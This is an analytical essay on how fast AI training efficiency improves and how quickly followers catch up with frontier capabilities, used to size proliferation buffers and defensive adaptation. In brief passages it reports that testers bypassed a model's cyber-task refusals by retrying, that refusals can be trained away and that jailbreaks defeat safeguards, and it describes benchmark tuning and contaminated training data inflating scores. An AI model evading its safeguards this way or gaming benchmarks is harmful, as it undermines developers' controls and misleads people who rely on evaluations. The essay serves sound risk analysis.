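The premise may not hold for 2026. If Anthropic's actual compute grew 4.5x, its recent pace of 22 points a year implies a frontier rate of 16x under the original Llama conversion and 7x under the Llama 2 conversion. The best guess for the catch-up rate lies between the two. Faster compute growth would lower both figures, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how fast its compute grew. Nobody has published a catch-up rate for the same months either, so that rate may also have risen.

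Even where the premise holds, it covers only the contribution of better methods. With larger training runs included, the 14-point trend corresponds to effective compute growing about 9x a year with the Llama 2 conversion, 15x with the original Llama conversion and 56x with the Llama 3.1 conversion. The best models have therefore been improving about as fast as the cost of training a model to a given capability has been falling, or faster.

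## Why the two rates differ

A method that halved everybody's compute requirements would raise the catch-up rate and the frontier rate equally. The rates differ when an improvement helps leaders and followers unequally. Many of the improvements behind recent progress do this, some favouring followers and others favouring leaders.

### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation works only once a stronger model exists, so it mainly raises the catch-up rate. Some of the best public evidence comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to generate 800,000 training examples, then trained smaller open-weight models on them without reinforcement learning. The table shows the results for four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with R1 and an older OpenAI model for comparison. AIME 2024 is a mathematics competition for American school students, and LiveCodeBench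 tests programming.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Distilled Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Distilled Qwen2.5-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Distilled Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
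| Distilled Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | – | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

How much of its teacher's score a student keeps depends on the test. The 7-billion-parameter student kept 95% of R1's score on MATH but only 57% on LiveCodeBench. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distillation cut the pretraining compute needed for a given score severalfold on GPQA Diamond and by orders of magnitude on MATH.

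Guo and colleagues also tested what a follower can learn without a teacher. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-32B solved 47.0% of the AIME problems, while the distilled version solved 72.6%. Because both versions started from the same model, this is strong evidence that learning from a better model helps a follower. But no student in the table matched R1 on any test, and Guo and colleagues think that going further may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

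These four tests cover only mathematics, science and programming. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader comparison. Its 32-billion-parameter model came close to Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B after training on about a sixth as many tokens, which took about a sixth of the pretraining compute because the models are the same size. Epoch AI describes Olmo 3 as outperforming the best open models of its size, but the paper says only that it narrowed the gap. An updated version with more reinforcement learning scored higher than Qwen 3 on AIME 2025 (78.1% to 70.9%) but lower on GPQA (57.5% to 67.3%). Distillation was only one part of the training, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold reduction as an upper limit on distillation's contribution.

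Based on this and similar cases, Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs by a factor of several, but probably less than ten, across a broad range of skills. The reduction can be much larger for a single narrow skill, and many dangerous capabilities are narrow.

However, small models can't learn everything a larger model can do. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad set of capabilities. OpenAI's "mini" models, for example, often do worse on tests that require recalling many facts. Leading companies can also keep their best models private, which prevents others from distilling them.

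If a follower does have access, it doesn't need much data. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens, and thinks the Chinese developer MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Some distillation happens by accident. DeepSeek trained the base model behind R1 on ordinary web pages and e-books, but found that some of the pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models.

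Distillation may keep the catch-up rate high, or it may lower costs only once. In the comments on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, one reader argued that once everyone distils, small models improve only as fast as the large models they are distilled from. Steve Byrnes, who wrote the post, replied that each new large model is better, so a smaller model distilled from it can reach the same score.

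Distillation gives a one-off saving for each new capability, because the first model to reach that capability has no teacher and later models do. Suppose other improvements cut the compute needed by 3x a year, and distillation cuts it by another 5x as soon as a teacher exists. The compute needed would fall 15x in the first year and 135x over three years, which averages only 5.1x a year. A rate measured in the first year would greatly overstate the annual rate over a longer period.

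Synthetic data, meaning training data that a model generates, can also raise the frontier if there is a way to check it. AlphaGo Zero learned Go from games against itself, with no stronger player to imitate. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming is similar, since a computer can check the answers.

### Copying a known result

A developer that knows something is possible can put all its effort into reproducing it. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers released their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that one of these, DeepSeek's R1, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and guesses, very roughly, that o1 took ten times as much.

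Part of that difference may arise because the largest developers are more cautious. A failed training run costs them so much that they may prefer proven methods, while developers with less compute have more reason to try risky ways of saving it. The first model to reach a capability would then be unusually expensive to train, which would inflate the catch-up rate, as xAI's inefficient Grok 3 did.

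Copying mostly reduces research time and failed experiments, which the catch-up rate doesn't include. It doesn't eliminate all experiments, though. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs.

Leaders also copy followers, since they read the papers that DeepSeek and others publish, and researchers move between companies in both directions. Epoch AI doubts that copying favours followers enough to make up for having a tenth of the compute. Copying is probably a weaker cause than distillation.

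### Methods that need large training runs

Some methods favour the leaders instead. The best-studied example is the transformer, which replaced the LSTM as the leading architecture for language models in about 2017. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of small sizes for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. A transformer trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM with the same loss, and one trained with 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP was 26 times as efficient.

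The gain grows because the two scaling curves have different slopes. The researchers fitted the usual scaling law to each architecture:

L − 1.9 = a × C^(−α)

Here *C* is actual training compute and the unavoidable loss is 1.9. The exponent *α* is 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To reach the same loss, an LSTM needs compute proportional to the transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093/0.067, or 1.39. The efficiency gain therefore grows as C^0.39, so it increases by a factor of about 2.4 for each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute.

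At 2 × 10²³ FLOP, the extrapolated total gain over the LSTM is 21,400x. Switching to an early transformer contributes a factor of 846. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between parameters and data, contributes a factor of nearly 10, and the other improvements in the study contribute a combined factor of only about 2.5.

Published improvements also add up to less than their separate results suggest. Removing four newer transformer components one at a time implied a combined saving of 3.4x, but the actual saving was 1.3x. A follower who combines many such improvements may therefore gain less than expected.

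Forethought points out that, by the same estimates, a developer whose compute stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP would have gained 155x from better methods between 2017 and 2025, instead of 21,400x. That is about 1.9x a year instead of 3.5x, so the leaders would have benefited considerably more.

Epoch AI called the extrapolation heroic, and it is even longer for LSTMs because their experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP. A revision of the paper lowers the total gain by 2023 from 6,930x to 3,360x. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% can move that figure to anywhere from 485x to 35,860x, even with the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed.

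Nobody has tuned large LSTMs as carefully as transformers. Gundlach and colleagues improved one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9 just by turning off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training. Better settings might further shrink the gap between LSTMs and transformers.

Even if the numbers are right, the switch from LSTMs to transformers can't explain why the two rates differ today, because leaders and followers have all used transformers for years. A series of ever larger transformers with no new methods would seem to gain 63% in efficiency every year when compared with an LSTM, but would gain nothing when compared with an ordinary transformer. Scale can affect the frontier rate now only if newer methods also work better in larger runs.

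The gain from some algorithmic improvements apparently grows with compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* credits mixture-of-experts models with a constant 2x gain, but Forethought cites two studies in which it grows. One puts the gain at 7x at 10²² FLOP, and the other at 20x at 10²⁰ FLOP.

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, argues that the most important advances usually depend on scale. Josephson calls these methods "compute-dependent" and notes that they can even harm small models. On this account, such methods, chiefly the transformer and its derivatives, produced perhaps 99% of the total efficiency gain. Developers with little compute would then struggle both to discover the best methods and to benefit from them.

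Davidson objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading company may use hundreds of advanced chips, far more than most independent researchers have.

The experiments behind Josephson's argument are much less conclusive. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) trained models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Two methods they classed as compute-dependent were only 52% and 67% as efficient as the baseline in the smaller model. Both nearly matched the baseline in the larger model, so neither showed a net gain at either size.

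Three methods that were supposed to help equally at any scale gave a combined saving of 3.5x in the smaller model but only 1.8x in the larger one. If the saving keeps shrinking as models grow, these methods help followers more than leaders. But two model sizes and short training runs are not enough to establish a trend.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only when there is enough training compute to use them. In that case, even a sudden leap in algorithms would do little to advance the frontier until developers had more compute.

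Reinforcement learning may also depend on scale. DeepSeek's researchers first tried it on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters and saw no meaningful improvement on AIME, but it worked on models with 32 billion parameters or more. However, it also worked on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, which reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's finished version. A model's earlier training may therefore matter as much as its size.

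Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably works better at scale, but considers the question unsettled. If so, the leaders gain first, and distillation then passes some of the gain to small models that could not have learned as much on their own.

### Better data and better recipes

Most of the efficiency gain in Patel and Han's experiment came from data (12.0x, against 3.7x from better recipes). Their oldest dataset, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. One of the newest, Ultra-FineWeb, contains text that a classifier selected from a much larger collection of web pages as likely to improve a model. Both are public, so a follower can use them immediately.

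Patel and Han suspect that larger models gain less from this kind of selection. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that pattern when they trained models on 670 million tokens of web text and on versions of it that had passed through one of five filters. A model with 15 million parameters still did better on four of the filtered versions than on the full text after training on 100 billion tokens, many of them repeats. Models with 330 million parameters or more did best on the unfiltered text if they trained for long enough.

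The leading models are still far from the point where filtering stops helping. Mohri and colleagues predict that a collection of 240 trillion tokens might be best left unfiltered once training compute reaches about 10³⁰ FLOP, 50,000 times the compute used for GPT-4. Filtering therefore probably still improves the best models, but by less than it improves small ones, which helps the small ones catch up faster.

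Private data has the opposite effect, at least at first. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including reinforcement learning environments. Their own models benefit immediately, while followers get part of the benefit later through distillation. The spending suggests the gains are large, but outsiders can't measure them.

The 3.7x gain from better recipes probably understates how much those recipes advanced the frontier, if Patel and Han are right that model research mainly made larger training runs possible. One of their examples is FlashAttention, which speeds up a central step of the transformer by moving less data inside the chip.

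A developer who trains only small models gains little from such research. The argument is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it, because all its models were small.

### Extra computation at run time

A model can make up for less training by computing more each time it answers. On competition mathematics problems from 2024, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem and solved 61.8%, while GPT-4o wrote 711 tokens and solved 24.7%.

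Leaders and followers can both have a model attempt a problem many times and submit its most common answer, but a small model gained more from this in DeepSeek's tests. The distilled 7-billion-parameter model solved 55.5% of the AIME 2024 problems with one attempt each and 83.3% with 64, which was more than R1 solved with one attempt. R1's score rose from 79.8% to 86.7% with 64 attempts.

This works only if the model already reasons fairly well. GPT-4o improved by just four points with the same procedure. Voting also requires short answers that are easy to compare, which rules out most practical tasks.

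An estimate of the catch-up rate would count the small model as matching R1 with much less compute, because training compute doesn't include the 64 attempts. Run-time computation inflates estimates of the frontier rate too, and public data can't show which rate it inflates more.

### Training aimed at benchmarks

Developers use the same metrics to measure progress and to guide further training, as *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. Scores can therefore rise faster than the capability they are supposed to measure.

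Preparing models for a test biases both rates upwards, but probably the catch-up rate more. The first model to reach a score may date from before developers paid much attention to the test, while developers of later models have had time to prepare for it. Suppose such preparation adds 5 points to a later model's score on GPQA Diamond. If a tenfold increase in compute is worth 12 points, the measured saving in compute will be too large by a factor of 10^(5/12), or 2.6.

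New exam questions are a partial check for benchmark tuning. R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME 2024 problems and 75% of the 2025 problems, which appeared after its training, so most of its skill was real. The distilled 32-billion-parameter model's score fell further in Ettinger and colleagues' tests, from 70.3% to 56.3%. This fits Epoch AI's suspicion that distilled models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks. However, a weaker model would also lose more points if the 2025 problems were harder.

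Test results can be meaningless when the training data include the test. Ettinger and colleagues cite research in which reinforcement learning raised scores as much with spurious rewards as with correct ones when the data were contaminated this way. Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders can rarely rule out contamination.

Epoch AI thinks benchmark-targeted training should make people only slightly more sceptical of fast estimates, because models' skills do carry over beyond the benchmarks to some extent. Epoch AI doesn't estimate the size of the bias.

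### What the published estimates describe

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes gives a separate explanation for each of the three estimates of 3x to 4x a year. Byrnes argues that the 2024 estimate from pretraining loss mostly reflects the switch from LSTMs to transformers, whose benefit kept growing as training runs got larger. Byrnes accepts that the price of using a model falls 3x a year after adjusting for hardware and competition, but attributes this mainly to distillation.

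Byrnes thinks Amodei's estimate of 4x a year includes some double-counting. For example, a company might buy more chips and find that connection problems reduce the share of their capacity it can use from 60% to 40%. If its engineers then restore the share to 60%, the company might record a 1.5x gain in efficiency, although the work only made the new chips as useful as the old ones. Anyone who multiplies that gain by the growth in compute counts it twice.

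Without these effects, Byrnes estimates much slower progress. Changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer and Chinchilla scaling, have probably improved training efficiency less than tenfold, or about 30% a year.

Several readers disagreed. One pointed out that the 2024 dataset includes many models from after 2018, with different dates and amounts of compute. If later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the fit should have shown no progress. The objection is good in principle, but compute and date rise together so closely in the data that the fit may not separate them well, so Byrnes's explanation is possible but unproven.

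The criticism of Amodei's figure also has a weakness because he gave 4x as a guess at the current rate and cited an estimate of 1.68x from 2020. The total gain could therefore be much smaller than seven years at 4x would imply.

The tenfold figure is uncertain. Byrnes first guessed 3x to 5x and raised it after readers listed methods that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* had not tested. One reader credited the Muon optimizer alone with about 2x. Gundlach replied that the paper covered only developments up to mid-2023.

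The same reader noted that DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher matched two open model families from 2023 on a benchmark, using about a tenth of their compute and apparently no distillation. Byrnes answered that Gopher's training data included far more books. Without experiments that vary the data and the algorithm separately, neither explanation can be ruled out.

Byrnes also leaves out reinforcement learning and training on human feedback because they are hard to express as efficiency gains. Yet a small model with this training can match a larger one without it, which saves training compute, and it also improves the best models. Byrnes's 30% a year therefore describes only one component of progress, which both rates include. The difference between the rates must come mainly from what that figure leaves out, such as better data, stronger teachers, reinforcement learning and the advantages of scale.

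## Sizing a buffer against the spread of a capability

A group that wants one dangerous capability only has to reach the level at which that capability first appeared, and that level stays fixed as the best models improve. The length of a proliferation buffer therefore depends on the catch-up rate. The frontier rate affects how far ahead the best models are when the group reaches that level. A larger lead may help defenders, but it does not slow the group down.

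### The waiting time

Suppose a developer first reaches a capability with a training run of *C*₀ FLOP, and the compute needed to match it then falls by the catch-up rate, *r*, each year. After *t* years, a follower needs C₀ / r^t. If the follower can afford *B* FLOP, the buffer ends after *T* years, when the requirement has fallen to *B*:

C₀ / r^T = B

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

T = ln(C₀ / B) / ln(r)

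Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, by Epoch AI's speculative estimate. If a capability first appears in a model of that size, a follower who can afford 5 × 10²³ FLOP faces a 1,000-fold gap. The follower's compute would cost about $1.6 million at the price Magic reported for its smaller run, which a start-up could pay. If the compute needed for the capability falls 10x a year, the follower has to wait three years.

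The follower's money also buys more compute each year, about 1.4x more at the two-year doubling time that Heim and Pilz give for hardware. If *h* is this yearly factor, the formula becomes

T = ln(C₀ / B) / (ln(r) + ln(h))

The table gives the wait in years. Only the last column includes cheaper hardware.

| Catch-up rate | 10-fold gap | 100-fold gap | 1,000-fold gap | 1,000-fold gap, hardware 1.4x cheaper each year |
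|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 | 4.8 |
| 10x | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 20x | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 60x | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

Cheaper hardware shortens the wait by a year and a half when algorithmic progress is 3x a year, but by less than two months when it is 60x. Growth in the follower's spending also shortens the wait, and again the effect is smaller when progress is faster. At 20x, a follower who also doubled the budget every year would wait 1.7 years instead of 2.1.

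Errors in the compute estimate change the wait fairly little because the formula uses the logarithm of the gap. If *C*₀ is really three times the estimate, the wait is a year longer when *r* is 3x and about three months longer when *r* is 60x. The choice of *r* matters more, especially at the low end. For a 1,000-fold gap, raising *r* from 3x to 10x shortens the wait by 3.3 years, while raising it from 20x to 60x shortens it by about seven months.

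### Getting the capability without training it

The formula describes a follower who trains a model from scratch. Followers can also take several cheaper routes, any of which can end the buffer early.

A developer who publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Users can often train away the model's remaining refusals. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a cyber task, but the testers got past this by retrying a few times.

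Theft and leaks have the same effect. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) notes that Meta's Llama leaked online a week after Meta made it available to researchers on request.

Someone who rents a closed model doesn't need its weights. They can use the capability from the day the developer starts selling access, and only the developer's safeguards limit what they can do with it. Bernardi and colleagues point out that jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, defeat many of these safeguards.

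A follower can also take somebody else's open model and train it on a stronger model's answers. For a 32-billion-parameter model, one pass over the 4 billion tokens that Epoch AI estimates for distilling R1 takes roughly 6 × 32 billion × 4 billion, or 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about a five-thousandth of the compute used to produce R1. The student model learns only part of what R1 can do, but that may be enough for someone who wants a single skill.

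If distillation cuts the requirement once by a factor *d*, the gap in the formula shrinks from C₀ / B to C₀ / (B × d). At 3x a year, a fivefold reduction shortens the wait for a 1,000-fold gap from 6.3 to 4.8 years, and a hundredfold reduction, which is conceivable for a narrow skill, shortens it to 2.1 years. This correction is valid only if the estimate of *r* excludes distillation. Otherwise, it counts the reduction twice.

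*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of open-weight release, allows for such routes by giving each actor an acquisition hazard as well as a time until a substitute is available. A simple version shows how much the hazard matters. Let λ be a constant yearly hazard that someone publishes or steals the weights. The chance that the buffer lasts the full *T* years is e^(−λT), and the expected wait is

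(1 − e^(−λT)) / λ

With *T* = 3 and λ = 0.5, the buffer has only a 22% chance of lasting three years, and the expected wait is about 1.6 years. With λ = 2, the expected wait is about six months whether *T* is 1.7 years or 6.3. The catch-up rate of a small follower therefore hardly matters when developers quickly publish models with the capability, but it does matter when every developer able to train such a model tries to withhold it.

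Once a model's weights are public, the remaining barrier is the cost of running it, which is often low. AISI spent about $85 running Claude Opus 4.6 on one attempt at a long simulated attack on a company network, using 100 million tokens. At advertised prices, an attempt of that length would cost an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model got less far. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

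### Delays that the formula leaves out

Experiments make the wait longer because they use compute that a follower could otherwise spend on the final training run, which is all that *B* counts. Most developers use more compute for experiments than for the final run. If a follower with a total budget of 10²⁴ FLOP needs three-quarters of it for experiments, *B* is only 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP. If the compute required falls 20x a year, this adds five and a half months to the wait.

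The final training run also takes time, and the leaders keep improving while it runs. Epoch AI uses three months as an example. For a reasoning model, the follower probably also has to build practice environments for large-scale reinforcement learning.

Some followers lack knowledge rather than compute. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 greatly improved protein structure prediction, and a small academic team built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. The team knew the broad outline of DeepMind's design but not the specific architecture or the training methods, which DeepMind published the same day RoseTTAFold came out. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a measure of structural accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimates that training RoseTTAFold took about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly half as much as AlphaFold 2. (The estimate for AlphaFold 2 is far above the 10²⁰ FLOP that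 Pilz and colleagues gave for AlphaFold.) With so small a difference in training compute, compute was hardly an obstacle, and the team presumably spent most of the seven months working out the method.

### Three cases

AlphaFold 2, o1 and GPT-5 each had a follower with a known release date and a rough compute estimate, so we can use them for a crude check of the formula. The table uses Epoch AI's compute estimates. The last four columns give the formula's predicted wait, in months, at each catch-up rate.

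| Leader and follower | Compute gap | Actual wait | 3x | 10x | 20x | 60x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 and RoseTTAFold | 2.1x | 7 months | 8.3 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| o1 and DeepSeek-R1 | 10x | 4.3 months | 25 | 12 | 9.2 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 | 11x | 5.7 months | 27 | 13 | 9.7 | 7.1 |

RoseTTAFold took longer than the formula predicts at 10x or more, and it never quite matched AlphaFold 2, the system it was modeled on. The two language models arrived sooner than the formula predicts even at 60x.

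The wait for R1 was just over four months, from 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1, to 20 January 2025. If the tenfold gap is right, the compute requirement fell at a rate of about 600x a year, which is not thought to be the usual pace. But the estimate of o1's compute is a guess. If o1 took only four times as much compute as R1, the formula gives a wait of 4.1 months at 60x a year. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, which would make the real wait longer.

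A better explanation for the quick match is that reasoning training was a new method that a developer could add to an existing base model, and DeepSeek already had a strong one. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. A sudden improvement like this can let several developers reach a new capability at almost the same time, without a long period of falling costs.

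Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored slightly below GPT-5 on the ECI, within two points, and the compute estimate for GPT-5 is speculative. These are also cases in which somebody caught up quickly, so they understate the typical wait. Even so, a planner who assumed a rate of 3x a year would have expected a wait of more than two years in both cases, when the actual wait was less than six months.

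Bernardi and colleagues cite a slower case, in which a company called Mosaic offered in 2022 to train a model as good as GPT-3 for a tenth of the 2020 cost. The cost in dollars fell 3.2x a year, or about 2.3x after allowing for cheaper hardware. The offer predates reasoning models and was made before distillation from strong chatbots was common.

### How far open models trail

Comparing the best open-weight models with the best closed ones gives a wider check. The table lists recent estimates of how far behind the open-weight models are.

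| Models and skills compared | Lag |
|---|---|
| Best open-weight models on the ECI, October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Best open-weight models on the ECI, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | about 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, overall | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3, cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |
| Open-weight models on public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
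| Open-weight models on private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| Models that run on one gaming graphics card, August 2025 | 6 to 12 months |

Epoch AI made the ECI estimates and the estimates for GLM-5.3 and gaming cards. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from six months earlier overall and one from four months earlier on cyber skills. AISI estimates a lag of four to seven months for the same model. The public and private benchmark figures come from *How far behind are open models?*, which used about 110 comparisons on 17 benchmarks.

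These lags are much shorter than the waits for a 1,000-fold gap because the open-weight developers following the frontier have large training budgets. Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, roughly a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. Once developers publish their weights, people with gaming computers can get free models that no individual could have trained. Epoch AI found that a graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier, although small models are more likely to be tuned to benchmarks, so the practical lag may be somewhat longer. For these users, the length of the buffer depends on the budget of the richest developer willing to publish its weights, plus the time it takes to fit the capability into a small model.

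The four-month figure may also be too short. Epoch AI puts the matching gap at 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, a gain of 8 points takes almost seven months.

The longer lag on private benchmarks supports the same conclusion, because developers can't tune their models to questions they have never seen. However, *How far behind are open models?* cautions that testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower the scores.

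Most of these studies also measure the lag backwards, by taking an open model and finding how long ago a closed model first reached its level. A defender needs the forward-looking lag, the time until today's best capability spreads, which nobody can observe yet. The backward-looking data also omit capabilities that open models have never matched.

Average scores can hide what a model can and can't do, as with Kimi K3, Moonshot's July 2026 model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, which tests writing exploits for known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. That was higher than any earlier open-weight model in the comparison, but Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target, in any of the 41 tasks. The best closed models achieved it in 20 tasks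 on average. In a simulated 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best closed models, but it completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

It is unclear whether the lag is growing. AISI found that the lag on cyber skills had narrowed from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. *How far behind are open models?* found that the overall lag had grown since R1 came out in January 2025. These findings can both be true because they measure different skills. AISI also warns that its result does not predict how soon open models will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which made unusually large jumps in cyber capability in April 2026.

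### Following without overtaking

In April 2026, Epoch AI concluded that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute can follow them but probably can't overtake them. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined.

Copying and distillation narrow the gap, but Epoch AI guesses that they don't quite close it. To overtake the leaders, followers would have to find better methods faster than the leaders do, which is unlikely because testing ideas takes compute. The leaders also pay junior researchers roughly twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for purchasing power. OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models.

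Epoch AI does not rule out an upset, and admits that the inventors of some of these methods may not have needed so much compute. The gap could also widen, since American companies are building far larger data centres, export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy, and the leaders may gain more from using AI in their own research. But Chinese companies can rent or smuggle chips, and China may eventually make enough of its own, which could narrow the gap.

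This conclusion is reassuring for a company worried about competition, but much less so for someone planning a proliferation buffer, because a follower can obtain a dangerous capability that the leaders had last year without overtaking anyone. With a tenfold gap, the formula gives a wait of one year at a catch-up rate of 10x a year, and about seven months at 60x a year. A hundredfold gap would double the wait at any catch-up rate.

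### Using the time

Toner's 2025 case for using the adaptation buffer was a response to a plan by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They proposed keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into models. Toner thinks each measure may be useful for a while, but not as a permanent barrier.

Besides better forecasting, Toner wants developers to lengthen the buffer by keeping new models private for months or years before comparable open models appear. For cyber risks, Toner suggests helping critical infrastructure operators rework their security and putting the best models' skills into widely used defensive software before attackers have them. For biological risks, the suggestions include broad-spectrum antivirals and better outbreak monitoring. Toner presents these as sketches by a non-specialist.

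Bernardi and colleagues offer a more systematic way to look for such measures. They trace harm through five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Most AI safety policy targets the first two stages. Adaptation targets the last three, on the assumption that the capability will spread, by avoiding dangerous uses, defending against the initial harm or remedying its wider effects.

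International justice agreements and better detection of intruders would deter AI-assisted attacks on a power grid. Information sharing and AI-assisted defence would make attacks less likely to succeed, and spare equipment and rapid repair plans would limit the damage. The paper does not rank these measures or estimate how well they would work. It notes that adaptation avoids a common drawback of restrictions, which can keep students and scientists from the same knowledge of viruses that a terrorist might misuse.

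Suppose a defence takes *P* years to build, the buffer lasts *T* years, and a clear forecast arrives *F* years before the capability first appears. The defence will be ready in time if *P* is no more than *T* + *F*. With a buffer of 1.7 years, a three-year programme would need 1.3 years of warning. Toner thought the world had already entered the adaptation buffer for AI that helps novices make known pathogens. OpenAI had reported at the time that its models were close to giving such help.

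Companies have begun to use these periods for defence. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports that when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Some sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its release had caused no catastrophe. That is mildly encouraging, but GPT-5.5 was a closed model whose developer could monitor and ban its users.

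In August, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) that Z.ai had at first given GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners. By mid-October, Epoch AI listed it as the top open-weight model for cyber skills, so the head start probably lasted about two months. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had told organisations to prepare for AI-driven attacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) takes this to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can limit such capabilities to benign users.

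How long a society needs also depends on how well prepared it is. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes indicators of preparedness, such as the supply of cybersecurity specialists and the protection of critical infrastructure. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes resilience part of the decision to publish a model. Under this approach, a model could be acceptable to release in a well-prepared society but too dangerous to release in a less prepared one.

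### Capabilities that favour the attacker

A long buffer is worth little if no defence works, and biotechnology is the usual worry. An attacker has to succeed only once, while defenders have to design a vaccine, manufacture it and give it to millions of people. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* quotes Dario Amodei on "an asymmetry between attack and defense in biology", though Amodei thinks future technology could shift the balance.

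Attackers can also adapt faster than defenders. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Clem Delangue, the head of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, replies that open models help defenders too, because a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos considers this argument overstated.

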